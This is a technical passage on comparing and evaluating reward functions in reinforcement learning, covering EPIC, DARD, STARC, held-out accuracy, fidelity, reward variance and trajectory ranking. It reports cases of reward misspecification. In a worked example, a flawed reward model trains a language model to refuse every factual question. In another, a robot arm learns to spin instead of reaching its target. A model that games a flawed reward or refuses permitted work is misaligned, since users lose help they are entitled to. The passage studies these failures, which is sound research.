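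To normalise, the engineer divides the canonical reward by some measure of its size, such as the square root of the sum of its squared values, which removes differences of scale. A canonical reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is. The engineer then measures the distance between the two normalised rewards, often by applying the same square-root formula to their difference.

In the two-state environment with a discount factor of 0.5, a random policy earns an average of 0.5 per step under reward A, so each state has a value of 1. The canonical reward is 0.5 for any action that leads to state 1 and −0.5 for any action that leads to state 0. Counting each of the four actions once, these values have a Euclidean norm of 1, so the reward needs no rescaling. Reward B, the shaped version, has the same four values, so its distance from A is 0. Reward C has the same values with opposite signs,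 so its distance from A is 2, the maximum. Two unrelated reward functions would be about 1.41 apart.

### An action that pays 2 or 0

Redistribution makes no difference in that environment because the agent's action determines the next state. Suppose instead that a machine has two buttons and a light. Whichever button the agent presses, the light turns red or green with equal probability, and the colour of the light is the state. Reward P gives 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. Reward Q gives 2 for pressing the left button if the light then turns green, and 0 otherwise.

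The left button is worth 1 on average under both functions, so every policy has the same expected return under P and Q. Value-adjusted levelling gives P and Q the same canonical form, so their STARC distance is 0, whereas EPIC keeps the outcomes separate.

| Button and light | EPIC form of P | EPIC form of Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left, green | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Left, red | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right, green | −0.5 | −0.5 |
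| Right, red | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correlation between these columns is 0.58, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.46. DARD gives the same distance because every outcome here is possible. The difference between the two rewards doesn't matter on the machine as it is, but it would if somebody rewired the machine so that the left button always turned the light red, because Q would then give no reward for either button.

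### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues measure the harm from a wrong reward by asking what could happen during training. Suppose training replaces policy π₁ with policy π₂, and the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high. The ground-truth return might fall all the same. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that this fall is always limited by

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (J_max − J_min) × d

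J is the expected ground-truth return, and J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest values of J that any policy can reach. A small distance then guarantees that the loss is a small fraction of J_max − J_min.

This definition covers any pair of policies, while the original paper's bound for EPIC covers only optimal policies. In the hallway, the reward function that swaps B and C has zero regret at the optimum, but a robot that switches from B to C raises its learned return while losing 5 out of a possible 8.1 in true return.

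A distance is *complete* if a large value always means that a large loss is possible. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some change of policy that the learned reward approves costs at least

L × (J_max − J_min) × d

Soundness rules out false reassurance, and completeness rules out false alarms. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance has both properties.

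Their argument is geometric. A policy can be described by a list of how often it takes each possible step, with steps taken later counting for less. Its return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that step. If each list is a point in space, a reward function is a direction, and policies have higher returns the further they lie in that direction. Two rewards that point in almost the same direction disagree only about how to rank policies with nearly equal returns. As the angle between them widens, it becomes possible to raise the return under one reward while greatly lowering it under the other. The canonical form removes the parts of a reward that don't affect how it ranks policies, and the distance then tracks the angle between what remains of the two rewards.

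Any two distances that are each sound and complete agree up to constant factors, so if one approaches zero, the other does too. Let W be the worst possible loss as a share of J_max − J_min. For the first distance, W is at least L₁d₁, and for the second, W is at most U₂d₂. Therefore d₁ is at most (U₂/L₁)d₂, and swapping the two distances gives a limit in the other direction.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC. That holds for the form of the guarantee, but its constants can be large and depend on the environment, so two STARC distances can differ considerably in practice.

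### How EPIC can have a regret bound and still be unsound

The previous section gave a regret bound for EPIC, but Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. Both results are correct because the loss is compared with a different quantity in each. EPIC's bound is proportional to the size of the ground-truth reward, whereas soundness requires a bound proportional to the range of returns that policies can achieve, which can be tiny even when the reward is huge.

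For example, suppose the true reward for the machine with the light is 1 for the left button and 0 for the right, plus 100 whenever the light turns green and minus 100 whenever it turns red. The learned reward has the same bonus and penalty but gives 1 for the right button and 0 for the left. The agent can't affect the light, so the best policy under the learned reward is to press the right button every time, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

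The light dominates both reward functions, so their EPIC correlation is 0.99995 and their distance is 0.005. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a random starting colour, the bound from the previous section allows a regret of

16 × 2 × 100 × 0.005 / 0.5 = 32

The real regret is 2, the most any policy could lose, so the bound of 32 is true but useless. Raising the bonus and penalty to 1,000 would cut the EPIC distance to 0.0005 without changing the regret, but the bound would stay at 32 because the reward would be ten times larger. A STARC distance averages out the light and reaches its maximum of 2.

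The range of achievable returns is a better yardstick than EPIC's here, because the test is meant to check whether the learned reward leads the agent to act correctly, and in this example it leads the agent to act wrongly at every press. One could still defend EPIC's yardstick if the gains and losses of 100 are real money, since the machine's owner may hardly notice a loss of 1 per press.

EPIC isn't complete either. Swapping the rewards of 1 and 0.5 in the earlier example leaves the ordering of policies unchanged under all dynamics, but the EPIC distance is positive.

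### Correlation with regret in random environments

To test whether the theory helps in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments with 32 states and four actions each. In each one, they drew 16 random pairs of reward functions and moved from one function to the other in 16 equal steps, which gave 49,152 comparisons. Without these intermediate functions, nearly all the pairs would have been unrelated. For each comparison, they found the best policy under each function, measured its regret under the other as a share of the achievable range, and averaged the two results.

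They then computed the correlation between this regret and each of 223 measures, most of them distances. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for the STARC distance that normalises and measures in the same way as EPIC. Without any canonical form, it was 0.618.

The choice of formula for size and distance also mattered. The table compares the square-root formula with one that sums absolute values, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The third row uses value-adjusted levelling without averaging over outcomes, so it removes shaping but not redistribution.

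| Canonical form | Square root of squares | Weighted absolute values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.835 |
| Value-adjusted, without averaging | 0.782 | 0.867 |
| Value-adjusted (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

In the first column, all of STARC's advantage over DARD comes from averaging over outcomes. In the second, the weights give impossible outcomes no influence and unlikely ones very little, which seems to have much the same effect. The highest correlation, 0.876, also came from a distance that skips the averaging and therefore lacks STARC's guarantees. The theory treats true STARC distances as equivalent up to constants, but their correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, and the worse ones scored below ordinary EPIC.

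The test environments probably favour STARC. Skalse and colleagues drew a separate random reward for every outcome of every action, so redistribution was common, while many practical reward functions depend mainly on the state. But the experiment favours EPIC in one respect. The intermediate functions change in the same proportion on possible and impossible steps, so the impossible steps still carry information about the difference. A neural network's errors on impossible steps may not be related in this way to its errors elsewhere.

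### An equivalent reward at a distance of 0.9

Reward distances can be calculated exactly in small environments but have to be estimated in larger ones. Skalse and colleagues estimated them in Reacher, comparing the usual reward with several alternatives. They used the square-root formula for both size and distance, so the distances range from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the ground truth | Exact distance | Estimate |
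| --- | --- | --- |
| Shaped version | 0 | 0.897 |
| Added second, less important target | Unknown, probably small | 1.257 |
| Random | About 1.41 expected | 1.378 |
| Sign reversed | 2 | 1.706 |

The distances rank the rewards in the right order, but their values are badly wrong. An equivalent reward gets a distance of almost half the maximum, and the reward with a second target scores nearly as badly as a random one.

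Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute differences, so noise can only increase it. This explains the first row but not the last, where the estimate is too low. A simpler explanation for both rows is that separate errors in the two canonical forms weaken the correlation between them. The estimated distances correspond to correlations of about 0.60 for the shaped reward, where the correct value is 1, and −0.46 for the reversed reward, where it is −1.

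Estimates of STARC distance in large environments should therefore include a shaped copy of the reference reward as a control. If the control's estimated distance is 0.9, a learned reward at 0.95 may be excellent, even though 0.95 would look like a failure without the control. An estimate with errors this large cannot support a regret guarantee, but it can still rank candidate rewards.

### Which dynamics should the distance use?

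Like EPIC's bound, STARC's guarantees need a reference reward. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions. Engineers can still compute the distance in continuous environments such as Reacher, but the theorems don't apply there.

The guarantees also hold only for the dynamics used to calculate the distance. The two reward functions that agree only while the floor is slippery have a STARC distance of 0 there, so measuring it on that floor would not reveal that they disagree on a dry floor.

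Skalse and colleagues answer that the developer should use the dynamics of the place where the agent will work. The developer doesn't need a complete description of those dynamics, because value-adjusted levelling needs only samples of where actions lead. The values Vπ can come from a different environment where they are easier to compute, as long as the averaging over outcomes uses the right dynamics. If the robot may meet several kinds of floor, the developer can compute a distance for each and focus mainly on the largest.

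This doesn't work for conditions that nobody has foreseen, where distances that ignore the dynamics have an advantage. Wulfe and colleagues concede that without knowledge of the dynamics, it is reasonable to treat two rewards as different even if they disagree only on steps that are currently impossible. Skalse and colleagues strengthen the original result for EPIC by proving that one constant limits the loss for all pairs of policies and all dynamics, although the limit is still relative to the size of the reward. No distance that removes only shaping in EPIC's way can be sound.

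For a hand-written reward function, it therefore makes sense to compute both EPIC and STARC, and to investigate any case where EPIC is large but STARC is small. For a learned reward function, a large EPIC distance might only mean that the network gives odd rewards to impossible steps, such as a robot teleporting. Checking which steps cause the disagreement would show whether any of them could become possible if the floor, building or robot changed.

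### When most steps are missing

All these methods assume that the engineer can look up the reward of any step. Sometimes the engineer has only a recording of certain steps and their rewards. A ten-by-ten grid with four actions has 40,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can take at most 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that the usual estimate of EPIC adds up the recorded rewards but divides by the number of steps there should have been, which in effect counts every missing step as zero.

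They demonstrate the error caused by missing steps in an example with eight states, where every step has a reward of 1 plus random shaping. The canonical reward should always be 0. Over 1,000 simulations, its standard deviation was 0 when the recording was complete, 2.84 when about a third of the steps were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds further averages over the states that follow the recorded steps, which cancels more of the shaping without requiring a record of every pair of states. In tests on two 20-by-20 environments with sparse recordings, SRRD gave distances between equivalent rewards that were closer to 0 than those from EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation with no canonical form.

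The paper also proves a smaller limit on leftover shaping error for SRRD than for DARD or EPIC. However, the theorem divides this error by a quantity that grows with the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has eight terms while the others have four. Part of SRRD's advantage may therefore come from how the error is defined, so the experiments are better evidence.

In a more practical test, Nyanhongo and colleagues used each distance to identify which agent had produced a set of trajectories. They did this by matching reward functions that were either inferred from the agent's behaviour or computed from a known formula. Their seven domains included StarCraft II battles and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of domain and reward type, and more accurate than DARD in 24, though often by only a few percentage points. The experiments didn't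 measure how much a policy loses by optimising the wrong reward, so they don't show how well any of the distances predicts that loss.

They left STARC out of the comparison because it needs value functions. They argue that computing these can take about as much work as training a policy, which comparing rewards directly was supposed to avoid. This seems too harsh, since STARC needs only the value of one fixed policy, which can act at random. STARC never has to find a good policy, so the training failure that sends the hallway robot to the wrong room cannot occur. But the values must still be accurate, and the Reacher result suggests that estimating them accurately is difficult even for a simulated arm with two joints.

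## Does agreement with held-out human judgements predict good behaviour?

Calculating a reward distance requires a reference reward function, but most developers have only human judgements. They usually measure *held-out accuracy* instead. They set some comparisons aside before training, then calculate the percentage in which the trained reward model gives the higher reward to the response or clip the person preferred, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

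Even a perfect reward model would score below 100%, because people disagree. Suppose each judge independently picks the better of two responses with probability p. Two judges then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree on 75% of pairs, p is about 0.85, so a model that always picked the better response would match a single judge only 85% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

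### Equal accuracy, unequal cost

Accuracy counts every wrong pair the same, but some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose a user asks a factual question and a language model can respond in four ways.

| Response | True reward | Reward from model 1 | Reward from model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Polite refusal | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
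| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The four responses form six pairs, and each reward model ranks five of them correctly, an accuracy of 83%. Model 1 scores a refusal above a correct answer, while model 2 scores gibberish above a wrong answer.

How much these errors lower the true reward depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Suppose the language model starts out giving correct answers 40% of the time, refusals 10%, wrong answers 40% and gibberish 10%. The developer can use best-of-n sampling, or train the language model on the reward until it always gives the highest-scoring response. The average true rewards are as follows.

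| Use of the reward model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Best of 4 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Best of 16 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| Full training | 2.0 | 10.0 |

Model 1 is still useful for choosing among four responses, because most sets of four contain no refusal. Sets of sixteen usually do contain one, and model 1 gives it the highest score. Training a language model fully on model 1's scores makes it refuse every question.

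### When does a low error guarantee a small loss?

In that example, the test at least covered every response the language model could give. Real test sets omit some, so a reward model can score almost perfectly on them and still train a terrible policy.

Suppose 1,000 responses are equally common in the test data, with true rewards spread between 0 and 10. The learned reward is exact for 999 of them but gives 11 to the worst response, which should get 0. Only 0.2% of pairs include that response, so the learned reward ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly, and its average error is 0.011. A policy that maximises the learned reward will still give the worst response every time.

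A short calculation shows what would rule this out. Let ε be the average size of the reward error on the test data. As in EPIC's regret bound, neither the trained policy nor the truly best policy gives any response more than K times as often as it appears in the data, so the error averages at most Kε on each policy's responses. Since the trained policy does at least as well as the best one under the learned reward, its loss of true reward is at most

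2 × K × ε

In the example, K is 1,000, so the bound is 22, and the actual loss is 10. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00005.

This guarantee holds only if the data include every response that either policy might give, as EPIC also requires. The error must also be small compared with 1/K, and training must find the policy that maximises the learned reward. For a fixed dataset with full coverage, a low enough error is always sufficient. But no single error level is low enough for every dataset, because the one bad response could be even rarer. If it were one response in a million, the average error would fall to 0.000011 and the loss would still be 10.

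Developers can keep K small by limiting how far the policy moves. In best-of-n sampling, no response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the original language model, so K is at most n if the test data come from that model. Training with a KL penalty of strength β has a similar effect. By the formula that Luo and colleagues used for the drawer-opening robot, K is then at most exp(range/β), where the range is the gap between the highest and lowest reward. The range in the example is 11, so with β = 11, K is at most 2.7. The bound falls to 0.06, though it now applies to the true reward minus the penalty. With β = 2, K can reach 245 and the bound is 5.4. The strong penalty is safe partly because it also prevents good responses from becoming much more common.

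Accuracy gives a weaker assurance than ε does, since it ignores the size of the errors.

### Picking the best answer and training on the reward

Experiments with language models show the same difference between the two uses. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, scores predicted best-of-n results well. For reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, a high score was necessary but not sufficient for good results. The paper therefore advises developers to adapt the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own training set-up rather than just use the finished model.

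Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report the underlying scores in enough detail to see what goes wrong. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user. For each question, one answer follows that user's particular wishes and the other ignores them, and human raters scored both kinds highly for general quality. To test whether accuracy on these pairs predicts later performance, Ma and colleagues used six reward models to guide a language model with half a billion parameters, using best-of-16 sampling and PPO. A larger language model judged the results against each user's list of wishes.

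| Reward model | Accuracy | Score, best of 16 | Score, PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork, 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

All six reward models improved the answers in best-of-16 sampling, even the one whose accuracy was barely above chance. The results varied much more with PPO. The best policies beat every best-of-16 result, but two of the six were worse than the untrained language model. Ma and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing kept these policies close to their starting point, and more cautious training might have avoided the worst results.

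The *Spearman correlation* compares two rankings, giving 1 if they are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between accuracy and later performance was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier sets of personalised comparisons had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. That is hard to accept, because six models in random order would reach a correlation of 0.37 about one time in four. Ma and colleagues stress that each accuracy has a narrow margin of error, because they tested on roughly a thousand pairs per domain, but the correlation is still calculated from six reward models.

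Most of the mismatch comes from the smallest InternLM2 model, which was the least accurate but had the second-best results. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. The model still matters, because a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected it first.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Researchers had already found a weak link between accuracy and policy quality. In synthetic experiments, Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024) found that reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), language models trained with moderately accurate reward models performed better than those trained with the most accurate ones.

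Agreement with held-out human judgements may fail to predict good behaviour because a reward model can choose the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies *generative reward models*, which write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. In the paper's example, a user says they froze during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such choices could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

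Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same language model with PPO. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. But the language model's average score on tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

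To check the reasons, Lai and colleagues had another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, write a reference explanation for each comparison and decide whether the reward model's reasons agreed with it. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The paper's *fidelity score* is the percentage of comparisons where both the choice and the reasons are right. The two models have similar accuracy (74.7% for RRM-32B and 74.1% for Qwen3-14B), but RRM-32B's fidelity score is 30.6%, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

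The table gives the Pearson correlation between each measure and the trained policies' average performance. The last two columns leave out RRM-32B and are calculated from the published scores for the other reward models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Fidelity | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
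| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The correlations of 0.366 for accuracy and 0.947 for fidelity appear to come from only seven reward models, so the difference between them is not decisive. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and from 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity. RRM-32B also accounts for much of the gap. Without it, fidelity is still the better predictor, but by a smaller margin.

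One pair of models is an exception to the general pattern. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further on correct choices alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose by 1.4 points and its fidelity fell by 4.4. The policy trained with this version scored 59.4, slightly higher than the 59.1 scored by the policy trained with the original. Training Qwen3-14B on both choices and reasons raised the policy's score to 61.7.

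The fidelity score also depends heavily on Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and graded the agreement. Lai and colleagues checked its grading against human annotators on 53 cases and found close agreement. They acknowledge that a comparison can have several valid reasons, so the score may penalise a sound explanation that differs from the reference. A written reason also may not reveal what caused the choice. Even so, this check takes far fewer resources than training a policy, and it gives grounds to distrust a model such as RRM-32B, which gave wrong reasons for more than half of its correct choices.

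### Counting only the harmful errors

Another approach is to keep accuracy but ignore the errors that training would not act on. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors those are for *policy gradient* methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. In their simplest setting, training changes a response's underlying score in the policy at a rate of

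probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Training makes a response with a below-average reward less likely, so an error that leaves its reward below average usually does no harm. An error on a very rare response also has little effect at first, but it can matter if training runs long enough.

Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the best response has a probability of 1% and a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has a probability of 30% and a reward of 0.8, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so training pushes the best response up at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre one at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around such a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time if the best one starts out rare enough. A reward model that wrongly gives the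 mediocre response −1 prevents this stall, because only the best response then has an above-average reward.

They saw a similar effect when training a language model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. If the model already satisfied one constraint far more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both could then work better.

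Their *harm-aware accuracy* does not count a wrongly ranked pair as an error if the rejected response's learned reward is below the policy's average for that prompt. In the earlier example with four responses, model 2 gives gibberish a reward of 1, below the policy's average of 4.3, so its error no longer counts and its accuracy rises to 100%. Model 1 gives the refusal a reward of 10, so its error still counts.

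Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy by training four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on each of 13 reward models. They repeated each run three times and used a separate reward model as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground-truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less ground-truth reward. But the Spearman correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would reach 0.4 nearly one time in ten.

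Harm-aware accuracy overlooks cases where the reward model scores a good response too low, which may explain some of this weakness. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 1 to gibberish, and the policy's average is 4. The measure does not penalise this error because training will not favour the gibberish, but training will not favour the correct answer either. Ignoring the error makes sense only if the preferred response was mediocre, and a comparison shows only that it was better than the rejected one. Weighting the pairs by how likely the policy was to produce them did not consistently help.

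These tests all used reinforcement learning, where an error that lowers a mediocre response's reward can keep training from stalling. Best-of-n sampling involves no gradual training, so such an error doesn't have this benefit.

### Why the spread of rewards matters

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor guide for training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to low *reward variance*, meaning that the rewards differ little across the responses the policy gives.

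Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often. Reward model P scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, in the correct order, and gives −1 to gibberish that the policy never produces. Reward model Q scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, with the last two in the wrong order. The variance of the reward across the three responses is about 0.00007 for P and 0.2 for Q. With P, the policy earns almost the same reward for each response, so the rewards provide little signal for training.

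Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

This minimum is about 14 times as long for P as for Q. Multiplying all of P's rewards by 100 would raise their variance, but developers often rescale reward models to a common range, which would undo the change. P's other rewards would still be close together after rescaling, because the −1 for gibberish takes up most of the range.

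The minimum applies to the ground-truth reward as well as the learned one. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore raise the true reward more slowly than a much less accurate one. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this. A learned reward with more variance sometimes trained a better policy than the ground-truth reward did. This may partly explain why moderately accurate reward models did best in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*.

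Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model might clearly separate a weak language model's good and bad responses, yet give nearly the same reward to all of a stronger model's responses. A benchmark that ignores the policy therefore cannot rank reward models correctly for every policy. Razin and colleagues also point out that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's stored responses may differ from its accuracy on the policy's own responses.

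A large spread in rewards is not enough to produce good behaviour. Model 1 in the earlier example gives the responses widely separated rewards, which only helps the language model learn more quickly to refuse. The spread doesn't matter for best-of-n sampling, which picks the response with the highest reward regardless of the margin.

### Ranking whole trajectories

In control tasks, a developer can ask someone to rank whole trajectories and compare the ranking with the one that the reward function implies. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the agreement with the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

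(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so, like accuracy, it treats every wrong pair as equally bad.

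The paper gives the example of a self-driving car. A successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. Anyone would rank these three in the same order as the reward function does, so the coefficient is 1. But the comparison can also include a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings now agree on five of the six pairs, and the coefficient drops to 0.67. To match the human ranking, the return for a crash would have to be below −90. Comparing only single trajectories would not have shown that the penalty was too small.

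Scaling the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the coefficient. In tasks that never end, neither does potential shaping, provided both sides of each comparison start from the same states. To get varied trajectories, Muslimani and colleagues collected them from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In a four-by-four grid where an agent has to find food and water, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200, but 12 may be too few in a larger environment with rarer ways to fail.

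The coefficient can also compare a learned reward with a known one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does this for five learning methods on three simulated robots, using trajectories from training. PEBBLE, an existing method, scored 0.88 on a running task but 0.35 on making a humanoid stand. The paper's own method scored 0.60 and 0.63 on the same tasks, respectively. So a method's agreement on one task is a poor guide to its agreement on another.

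Two small studies tested whether the coefficient helps engineers. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water grid. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. However, the "expert" ranking behind the coefficients came from the task's evaluation metric, not from a person. The study used the same metric to judge which policies were better, so the coefficients gave the practitioners information about the right answer.

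Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used real human judgements in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Eleven other practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function to fit those preferences. All 11 saw the return of each clip in a sample of pairs, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the reward functions from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

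### Human judges and scripted judges

Many experiments replace people with a *scripted judge*, which prefers whichever clip earns more of the environment's built-in reward. Even perfect agreement with this judge doesn't show that the built-in reward matches what people want.

Policies trained on human judgements often earn much less of the built-in reward. Muslimani and colleagues converted ratings from six or seven people on Hopper and Reacher into thousands of comparisons per person. They trained a separate reward model for each person, with either the standard cross-entropy loss or a new loss that approximates the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

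| Reward used for training | Built-in return, Hopper | Built-in return, Reacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from people, standard loss | 991 | −30.6 |
| Learned from people, new loss | 1,011 | −23.3 |
| Built-in reward | 2,540 | −3.5 |

This gap may exist because the reward models learned the raters' wishes badly, or because they learned them well but the raters wanted something other than the built-in reward. Hopper's built-in reward is mainly for moving forward quickly without falling, while a person watching clips might care more about a steady gait. The returns can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure only the built-in reward.

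The Lunar Lander results are easier to interpret, because the researchers measured the share of landings on the pad, which the human judge had deliberately prioritised. Reward functions learned from the 148 comparisons gave success rates of 50% with the standard loss and 70% with the new one, compared with 100% for the built-in reward. Here the shortfall must come mostly from the data or the learning method.

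The same paper shows why one built-in reward cannot suit everyone. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers expressed preferences for aggressive driving in one experiment and timid driving in another, using 118 comparisons. With the new loss, the aggressive preferences produced a reward function that no longer penalised collisions and gave a large reward for overtaking. The timid preferences produced a heavy collision penalty and no reward for overtaking. The trained drivers differed accordingly, and the timid ones finished in worse positions. A scripted judge based on the game's default reward would have marked at least one of these styles as a mistake, even though the researchers had asked for both.

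For Hopper and Reacher, the most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to ask the raters to compare clips of the policies trained on their judgements with clips of the policies trained on the built-in reward. If they preferred the policies trained on their judgements, the lower return would be due to a fault in the built-in reward rather than the learned one.

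## How can one find out what a learned reward responds to?

Suppose a lamp over room A comes on whenever the hallway robot goes in. The user compares many clips and prefers the ones that end in A. A reward function that gives x for entering A and y for the lamp coming on assigns x + y to every visit, so x = 10 with y = 0 fits the data exactly as well as x = 0 with y = 10. Both functions also predict held-out comparisons from the same building equally well. But if a switch in the hallway controls the lamp, a robot trained on the second function will stay in the hallway and flick the switch.

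Most ways of inspecting a reward function involve changing something, such as an image, an answer or part of the network, and measuring how the reward changes. For example, an engineer could test whether a reward responds to a lamp coming on or to the robot's position by using one clip in which the lamp comes on while the robot is elsewhere.

### Features that accompany success

*Causal confusion* occurs when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies what matters. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever a driver brakes. A model that learns from watching the driver may learn to reward braking when the light is on, although the driver brakes because of the traffic.

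A policy can make a similar mistake even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training, so agents may learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Inspecting the reward function cannot reveal this mistake, because the fault is in the policy.

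*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* gives an example in which the fault is in the reward. In the paper's Reacher experiment, a robot arm has to move its tip to a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the movements. The researchers mixed random actions into an expert policy to get trajectories of varying quality, and labelled 52,326 pairs using the true reward. The reward model trained on these labels ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs correctly. The table compares policies trained on the true and learned rewards, with results averaged over three random seeds.

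| | Trained on learned reward | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return under learned reward | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Return under true reward | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Success rate | 10% | 83% |

The arm trained on the learned reward folded up and spun. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the reward model had learned a small positive weight on speed.

A feature with a small weight can still dominate a learned reward if its value can rise far above the range seen in training. Suppose the reward subtracts 10 for each metre between an arm's tip and its target and adds 0.1 for each unit of speed. If speeds in the training clips stay below 5, speed adds at most 0.5 per step and rarely decides a comparison between clips. But an arm that spins at a speed of 200 gains 20 per step, more than the 10 it loses by missing the target by a metre.

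To check this explanation, the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs, including joint angles and speeds, and retrained the reward model. The more of these inputs they removed, the better the resulting policies performed.

### Saliency maps and altered inputs

A *saliency map* shows how sensitive the reward is to each part of the input. The simplest kind computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the reward changes as each input changes. An *occlusion map* blurs one region of an image at a time and records how much the reward changes.

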